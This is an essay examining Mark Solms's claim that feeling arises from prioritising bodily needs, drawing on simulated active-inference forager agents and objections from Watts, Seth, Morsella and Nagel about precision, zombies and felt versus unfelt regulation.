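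The agent ranks its needs as fractions on one scale, and puts them on a single scale again when it chooses a plan. According to the August paper's supplement, the reported runs left out the part of expected free energy that rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty. Each plan was therefore scored by the expected improbability of each reading under the agent's preferences, summed over all its needs and the steps of the plan. This fits the footnote in which Solms and colleagues accept a single final score, since the agent has a separate reading for each need and then adds up the improbabilities.

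### Changing what the agent senses or what it seeks

An arbiter could also make the urgent need count for more by changing what the agent wants. An agent that believes it is thirsty can pay closer attention to its thirst or place a higher value on water. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two methods separately and together. The world was harsher than in August because lack of oxygen was lethal. The agent was under water whenever it drank, and it lost two levels of oxygen at each step there and recovered one at each step on land. There was one square with food and one with water, and each episode lasted up to 120 steps.

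Agents that changed their preferences valued water at 15 minus their believed level of water, which ran from 0 to 10, and valued food in the same way. An agent with water at 3 and food at 7 would value water at 12 and food at 8. If either level fell below 1, everything that did not relieve that need received a penalty of 500, which gave the need nearly absolute priority. This rule again puts thirst and hunger on the same numerical scale.

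| Agent | Share of the episode survived | Approximate steps out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Even precision, fixed preferences | 0.56 | 67 |
| Precision moves to the urgent need | 0.83 | 100 |
| Preferences change with need | 0.67 | 80 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 |

These figures are the average share of an episode that the agent survived, so they are not comparable with the August figures, which counted only the trials that the agent survived to the end. The improvement from precision is fairly secure, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.44, but the improvement from preferences alone is not secure because its interval, from −0.06 to 0.27, includes zero.

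Changing preferences had improved survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the baseline agent did badly and reduced it by 0.11 on the other six. Grimbly and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment. It suggested that concentrating on one need is helpful in difficult conditions and harmful in easy ones, so they tested the idea on 72 new layouts, settling the analysis before they looked at the results. They sorted the layouts into three groups of 24 by the baseline agent's performance.

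The pattern did not hold up. Changing preferences had an average effect of −0.008 (practically zero) on the difficult layouts, +0.059 on the middle group and +0.190 on the easy group, so if anything it helped more where conditions were easier. Across all 72 layouts, changing preferences improved survival by 0.080 on average. Precision also helped, with an interval from 0.076 to 0.147. Using both helped by more than the sum of the two effects.

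The difficulty groups were rough because the baseline agent had the same measured survival on 51 of the 72 layouts: 0.083, or about 10 steps. A full store of food or water lasts that long, so on most layouts the baseline agent seems to have died without ever meeting one of its needs. The researchers separated the tied layouts by distance and geometry. The agents also plan only three steps ahead, and valuing water more does little for an agent that cannot plan far enough to reach it.

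Survival alone was not enough to tell which method an agent was using. The agents that changed their preferences kept their most endangered need further from its lethal limit. They also experienced a narrower range of bodily states, so they learned less about the states they rarely visited. The agents that adjusted their precision had more definite beliefs about their bodies. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that fitting models to an animal's behaviour will not determine which mechanism it uses, although measurements inside the animal might. The difference matters for Solms, who identifies feeling with the adjustment of precision. A thirsty deer would take the same route to the stream whether it was adjusting its precision or simply valuing water more.

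### What the ranking rule leaves out

The October agent ranks its needs by the same fractional formula as the August agent, but its stores now differ in size. Food and water have ten levels above empty, and oxygen has six. Suppose the agent is under water with food at 4 out of 10 and oxygen at 3 out of 6. The formula gives 0.6 for hunger and 0.5 for oxygen, so the agent attends to hunger. But its food will last four more steps, while its oxygen will run out in two if it stays where it is. Ranking needs by time left would put oxygen first. Time left is also a common scale, and a better one here, but using it requires knowing how fast each store is falling, which depends on the agent's location.

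The planner can partly correct a poor ranking because it still considers all three needs when it chooses a route. Ranking oxygen too low only makes the agent sense it less reliably. Under the October settings, the agent gets a correct reading 90% of the time for the need it attends to and 52.5% of the time for each of the others.

The agent did not learn how to rank its needs in either paper. The August paper calls a learned rule the natural next step, and Dulberg and colleagues likewise propose replacing their simple sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each need as circumstances change. With a learned rule, an agent might come to give oxygen more weight underwater. To learn this, the arbiter would need a measure of success, such as survival or the fall in a drive, and that measure would again cover all the needs at once.

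Neither paper claims that its agents feel anything. The August paper uses "attention" in a "narrow, operational sense", meaning only how the agent distributes its precision, and offers its comparison with biology as a source of hypotheses. In the September paper, however, Solms and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the simulations, write that agents of the kind they describe "may plausibly be said to feel something". They base this on the agent's having only indirect and unreliable access to its own body, so that it has to infer its needs, and on its giving priority to one need at a time. The agents in the August and October simulations also infer their needs from unreliable readings and give one need priority, by picking the largest of three fractions.

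## Whether the selected need has to be felt

The Cape Town agents select a need by picking the largest of three fractions, and it is hard to see why anyone would have to feel such a comparison. In *The Aspirational Zombie*, a blog post about *The Hidden Spring*, the science-fiction writer Peter Watts (2022) raised the same objection to Solms's account of animals. An animal deciding whether to leave its burrow has to consider how hungry it is, how many refuges there are and when it last saw a tiger. As Watts understands Solms, the brain works all this out unconsciously, and the animal feels only the result, as hunger or fear. Watts asks why, if the brain can do the difficult calculations unconsciously, it can't also do the simple comparison at the end.

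Part of Solms's answer in the book is that the brain sorts needs into categories instead of just comparing numbers. Watts thinks this doesn't help, because the brain can still rank the categories, and has to in order to establish which need comes first.

Solms partly agrees with Watts, because in one passage of his 2019 paper the midbrain ranks the needs before any feeling of hunger or thirst arises. The objection then applies to the next step, where the selected need becomes a feeling. An animal has to keep track of which need it is acting on and whether things are improving. But a satellite that turns its panels towards the sun when its battery runs low also records its current mode and checks the charge until it can go back to work. Solms therefore needs a reason other than the selection itself to think that the animal feels the selected need.

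### Different in kind, and felt

One of Solms's reasons for holding that the selected need has to be felt is that needs differ in kind. In the précis, he writes that categorical variables "are distinguished qualitatively, not quantitatively", and begins the next sentence "Hence, thirst feels different from sleepiness". He gives no argument for this step from the statistical sense of "qualitative" to the felt one, and a spreadsheet keeps weight and height apart without feeling the difference.

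He could object that a spreadsheet has nothing at stake. A human body does, and its survival depends on distinguishing blood groups. If someone with group A blood receives group B blood, their antibodies attack the foreign cells, and the reaction can be fatal. Yet nobody can feel which group they belong to.

The body regulates some needs separately without producing a distinct feeling for each. The heart needs both calcium and potassium within narrow limits, and extra calcium can't make up for missing potassium. The two therefore fit Solms's description of needs that the body must meet in their own right. Yet a potassium shortage produces no feeling like thirst. A severe shortage may make people weak, but a doctor needs a blood test to find out which mineral is responsible.

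A single variable can also give rise to different feelings. A body temperature of 35 °C differs from one of 39 °C only in amount, but feeling cold differs in kind from feeling hot. Solms could reasonably say that these are two needs, because the animal has to respond to them differently. The categories would then depend on what the animal can do as well as on which variables its body regulates.

He could say that the body handles potassium automatically, and that people feel only the needs that control voluntary behaviour. That position is consistent, but it implies that people feel a need because it has been selected, not because of its category.

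Solms's use of "qualitative" varies. In one passage of the 2019 paper, he calls unconscious states quantitative and conscious ones qualitative. In another, he grants that evolution might have found a non-conscious way to register and prioritize "inherently qualitative existential dynamics". If something can be inherently qualitative without being conscious, being qualitative isn't enough to make it felt.

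Solms and colleagues also try to show that feelings are tied to their function more closely than colours are. They start from John Locke's puzzle about colour. If one person's experience of red were like another's experience of green, nobody would notice, because both would call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights. Solms and colleagues argue that pleasure and pain are different, because someone who felt pleasure where others feel pain would make choices that soon killed them. They admit in a footnote that this shows only that if a feeling is conscious, there are limits on what it can be like.

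The argument is quite convincing about valence, but it doesn't extend to the qualities that distinguish one need from another. Suppose that from birth a deer's thirst had felt the way hunger feels to other deer, and its hunger the way thirst feels to them. Both feelings would still be unpleasant. If its instincts were attached to the right needs, it would go to the stream when it was short of water and graze when it was short of food. Like red and green, the two feelings could be swapped without anyone being able to tell from behavior, so the usefulness of keeping needs apart doesn't explain why thirst feels the way it does.

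### Good or bad for the organism itself

Feeling has three features in the 2026 paper: category, valence and priority. Solms and colleagues give most weight to valence, which they call subjective because a state is good or bad for a particular organism.

They explain this with the idea of a Markov blanket, a boundary across which a system and the outside world affect each other only through the system's senses and actions. In their simulation, one part of the program keeps the true state of the agent's body and surroundings, which the agent cannot read. At each step the agent receives a few limited readings, infers from them how its body is doing, and sends back an action. It may infer that a need is being met when it isn't. Solms and colleagues call these inferences subjective because they belong to the agent's own model, which can differ from the facts.

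Solms and colleagues then apply this to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived only among black and white things, and Jackson asked whether she would learn something new when she first saw red. They say that if Mary had studied feelings instead, she would know that a system with the features they describe must have subjective states, and so there must be something it is like to be that system.

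Even if they are right, Jackson was asking about more than this. A Mary who had never been thirsty might conclude that thirst feels like something without knowing what it feels like. She could also draw that conclusion only if she already accepted that such subjective states are felt.

Solms has warned against assuming that a point of view implies feeling. In 2019, he complained that Nagel and Chalmers sometimes forget that "subjectivity" and "consciousness" are not synonyms. In 2018, Solms and Friston wrote that one can attribute a subjective perspective to anything, even a computer or a zombie, and that the difficulty is saying when that perspective comes with feeling. According to the précis, a Markov blanket gives a system a point of view but doesn't make it sentient. So hiding an agent's body from it gives it a point of view only in a sense that, on Solms's own account, doesn't imply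 feeling.

A phone illustrates the difficulty. It can't observe its battery's charge directly, so it estimates it from readings such as voltage and current. The estimate is sometimes wrong, which is why an old phone may switch off while showing 20%. The phone also measures its temperature, and if it gets too hot, it may stop charging even though the battery is low. So it infers its condition from imperfect readings, treats two needs as separate and gives one of them priority. Running out of charge also stops it from working, even if the phone doesn't care about anything.

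Solms and colleagues would presumably deny that the phone feels anything. Its designers fixed its responses, and it doesn't try a different plan when a response fails. Solms and colleagues say their own agent uses uncertainty to choose its actions in situations it did not predict. But then the agent's use of uncertainty distinguishes it from the phone, and coping with unpredicted situations doesn't clearly require feeling either, as Ashby's homeostat suggests.

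A combination of features can have a property that none of them has alone. A single water molecule isn't wet, for example, but a large number of them together make a liquid that is. The phone therefore doesn't prove that Solms and colleagues have the wrong list, because a richer combination of the same features might feel. But chemists can explain how the attraction between water molecules makes the liquid cling to a surface, and nobody has explained in the same way how valence, category and priority together produce an experience. The blog SelfAwarePatterns also argues that, without perceptual and executive systems that react to them, affects are little more than automatic programs for action. On this view, they become conscious feelings only in a system that is already conscious, so it is "a bit circular" to make them the foundation of consciousness.

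### Precision and attention

Solms also identifies consciousness with the brain's adjustment of precision. In *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, a review of *The Hidden Spring*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2021) finds the idea interesting but points out that researchers usually associate adjustments of precision with attention. He says the relationship between attention and consciousness is still in dispute, but "they are not the same thing". Seth agrees with Solms that consciousness has its roots in how the brain regulates the body. He is unconvinced by Solms's treatment of the hard problem and by his claim to have a blueprint for a conscious machine, though he doesn't argue either point in detail in the review.

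Seth's objection matters for the selected need because paying attention to thirst may be different from feeling thirsty. If one can happen without the other, the brain could raise the precision of its thirst signals, and the animal could act on them, without any feeling.

Solms and Friston had already discussed evidence that attention and consciousness can be separated. Paying attention to a striped pattern shortens the afterimage people see when they look away, while consciously seeing the pattern prolongs it. Solms and Friston reply that precision operates at many levels of the brain. Attention usually raises the precision of detailed sensory signals at low levels, whereas seeing something normally involves confident beliefs at higher levels.

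This is a plausible account of the experiment, but it weakens the simple version of their theory. If raising precision sometimes produces attention and sometimes consciousness, then adjusting precision in general isn't consciousness. Solms and Friston say that feeling consists specifically of the precision of signals from inside the body. But they still have to explain why precision at that level is felt, since they accept that large parts of the human nervous system run on automatic settings that people do not feel.

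### Whether an unfeeling copy is possible

A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not determine whether anyone feels anything, and explaining how needs take priority would not explain feeling.

Solms thinks zombies seem plausible only because philosophers have concentrated on perception. In a seminar abstract, Solms calls feeling "conscious by definition", since nobody can feel something without feeling it. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether the state of a hungry mouse or a simulated forager is a feeling, just as the fact that every widow has been married doesn't establish whether the woman next door is a widow. Watts calls the claim a bit tautological and wonders whether that may be Solms's point. Solms and colleagues also allow that some affective functions need not involve consciousness,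 so the definition covers only the ones that do.

Solms and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that an "affective zombie" is logically impossible. Nagel's support would be significant, because Solms takes his definition of consciousness from him. But Solms and colleagues don't define "affective zombie", and the term could mean two things. If it means a creature that has feelings and doesn't feel them, it is impossible by definition, and its impossibility is trivial. If it means an exact copy of a thirsty deer that feels nothing, its impossibility would be a major result, because a complete description of the deer's body and brain would then settle whether it felt thirsty.

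Nagel's other work suggests how he might accept even the stronger claim without agreeing that Solms has explained feeling. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) argues that the workings of a body and the experiences of a mind must be inseparable, even though they seem separable, but he rejects the usual ways of reducing consciousness to something else. Someone in 1700 could have imagined water without hydrogen, because nobody yet knew what water was. If Nagel is right, people can imagine an unfeeling copy of the deer for a similar reason, and understanding why it is impossible would require a theory that nobody has yet.

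This is close to Solms's dual-aspect monism. Solms and colleagues quote a 2023 lecture in which Nagel says that Solms has made a persuasive case for affect as the core of conscious experience. Nagel adds that any evidence for the kind of monism he hopes for would appear most clearly in basic feelings such as hunger and thirst. That is a reason to study feelings, but it doesn't imply that describing how the brain ranks an animal's needs would explain those feelings.

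Solms concedes that something other than feeling could do the same job, just as animals can move without legs. This seems to conflict with the claim about zombies, but the two are compatible if that claim is about an exact copy of the mechanism. However, comparing feeling to legs assumes that such a copy would produce a feeling. Anyone can see why copying all of a horse's bones and muscles produces legs, but nobody can yet see why copying the mechanism that ranks its needs would produce a feeling.

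Solms and colleagues (2026) also describe zombies that are not copies, while discussing a test that researchers use on animals. Zebrafish that receive a drug such as cocaine in one part of a tank will return to that place, although the drug meets no nutritional need. Many scientists conclude that the fish like how it feels. Experts on animal and artificial consciousness who met in Kathmandu in 2024 chose this test in an informal poll as the most compelling one for non-human agents.

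Solms and colleagues expect that their agent would pass. If a place produced readings previously associated with food, the agent would infer that its need was being met there and keep returning until its growing deficit became too obvious to miss. They don't think passing would prove that it felt anything. A zombie that measured its nutrition accurately would stop going, but one with a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food would pass the test and soon run out of fuel.

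Both zombies lack the agent's uncertainty about its body, so both have a different mechanism from the agent's. The more difficult case is an agent with the same uncertain readings, inferences and changes of plan, but no feeling. Solms and colleagues think any agent with this mechanism would feel, but their zombie examples don't show this.

### What people feel and what they don't

People can report what they feel, so the pattern of felt and unfelt regulation in humans is better evidence than thought experiments about zombies. Solms contrasts blood pressure, which people don't feel, with breathing, which they feel when something threatens it. He explains the difference by whether the body has a ready-made response.

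In 2005, the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella proposed a different principle. He argued that people are conscious of a conflict when different brain systems call for incompatible movements of the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. Conflicts settled in other ways, such as through the muscles that change pupil size, stay unconscious on his account. One of Watts's readers recalled that Watts had earlier proposed a similar idea about competing drives, with the example of someone carrying a hot plate who wants to drop it because of the pain but also wants to deliver it.

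The following cases help to separate Solms's principle from Morsella's.

| Situation | What competes | What wins | What people usually feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in hot weather | Blood flow to the muscles and to the skin | A division that protects blood pressure | Heat and tiredness, but not the division |
| Holding one's breath under water | Staying down and breathing | Staying down, for a while | A growing urge to breathe |
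| Carrying a hot plate | Keeping hold and letting go | Keeping hold | Pain in the fingers |
| Looking around a room | Many things to look at | One of them, about three times a second | Usually nothing about the choice |

In severe heat, the runner's heart cannot pump as much blood as the muscles and skin could use together, so their needs conflict. The nervous system balances them without the runner feeling how it does so. One need can therefore take precedence over another without feeling. Solms and Morsella can both accept this, since the runner doesn't have to move any muscle at will to divide the blood.

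The diver and the person with the plate fit Morsella's principle better than Solms's. Solms says that people feel the need that has priority, but the diver feels an urge to breathe while staying under water, and the other person feels pain while holding on, so both feel a need they aren't acting on. Solms could say that the urge to breathe has priority for the diver's attention, even though it doesn't yet control the muscles. He could also use the exception for deliberately directed attention, but divers usually notice the urge without trying to. The first reply is better, but it means that a need can have priority without governing what the person does, and the bottleneck in action then no longer explains why the person feels this need.

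Eye movements are a problem for both principles. The eyes can point in only one direction at a time, and the muscles that move them are skeletal. Many objects compete for the next glance, but people mostly don't notice the competition or its result. The superior colliculi, which help Solms's midbrain system match needs with opportunities, are also important in choosing where the eyes go. Solms could reply that these choices are routine, and Morsella could reply that they involve no conflict between strong inclinations. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that having to select one option from many isn't enough for feeling.

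People can also feel a need when they cannot take any voluntary action. Occasionally a patient wakes during an operation while a drug still paralyses the muscles, and some of these patients remember pain. This doesn't refute either principle, because the brain systems that would normally move the body may still be competing.

Solms and colleagues also cite evidence from vision. If an experimenter keeps the image of a line perfectly still on someone's eye, the line soon fades from view. They take the fading to suggest that consciousness follows uncertainty, because a line that never moves is completely predictable. But cells in the visual system respond less and less to a constant image, so the line may fade because the signal has weakened.

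Overall, the human evidence supports a loose connection between feeling and needs that the body cannot handle by routine, but it cannot settle what the connection is. Feeling might help people deal with such needs, be the process of dealing with them, or be a side effect of the attention they require.

### Feeling as a means and feeling as the process

If feeling is only a means of setting priorities, the agents that learned from a single reward or chose among needs with an arbiter are plausible counterexamples to the claim that setting priorities requires feeling. Nobody can check directly that these agents feel nothing. But to argue that they must feel because they rank needs well is to assume that ranking requires feeling, which is the claim in dispute.

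Solms's weaker claim is that animals in fact set their priorities by feeling. If so, feeling must make some difference that the rest of the mechanism doesn't, and this is hard to test. Any drug that took away a mouse's hunger would also change its neural activity, so if the mouse then ranked its needs differently, an experimenter would not know whether the missing feeling was responsible.

If feeling is this kind of prioritizing, such machines may feel, and Solms has to say how much prioritizing is enough. The Cape Town foragers already have much of what he asks for. He could accept that they may feel something very simple, or name a condition they fail to meet.

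On this second view, the usefulness of prioritizing is no longer evidence for feeling. It explains why animals that set priorities survived, but it would explain this equally well if they felt nothing. Solms and colleagues say feeling evolved because it gives animals an enormous advantage. If feeling is the process, this is true, but it only means that the process gives them the advantage.

Support for Solms's claim would have to come from elsewhere, such as its success in predicting what people report. Physicists accepted that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules partly because this explained so many observations, including why a sealed gas presses harder on its container as it warms. To test Solms's claim in a similar way, researchers could try to measure when a diver's brain shifts precision from staying under water to breathing, and ask the diver when the urge to breathe began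 and how strong it was. If the urge regularly arrived long before the shift, or the shift happened without any urge, that would count against the claim. Solms and colleagues want researchers to agree in advance on methods for testing their agent, so that critics can't change the standard once it passes.

Even if human feelings followed the brain's priorities exactly, that would not settle whether machines that prioritize needs also feel them. Solms thinks consciousness depends on the computation, whatever carries it out. Seth, in his review, endorses the idea that consciousness is deeply bound up with being a flesh-and-blood living creature. The human evidence would fit both views, since all human subjects are alive.
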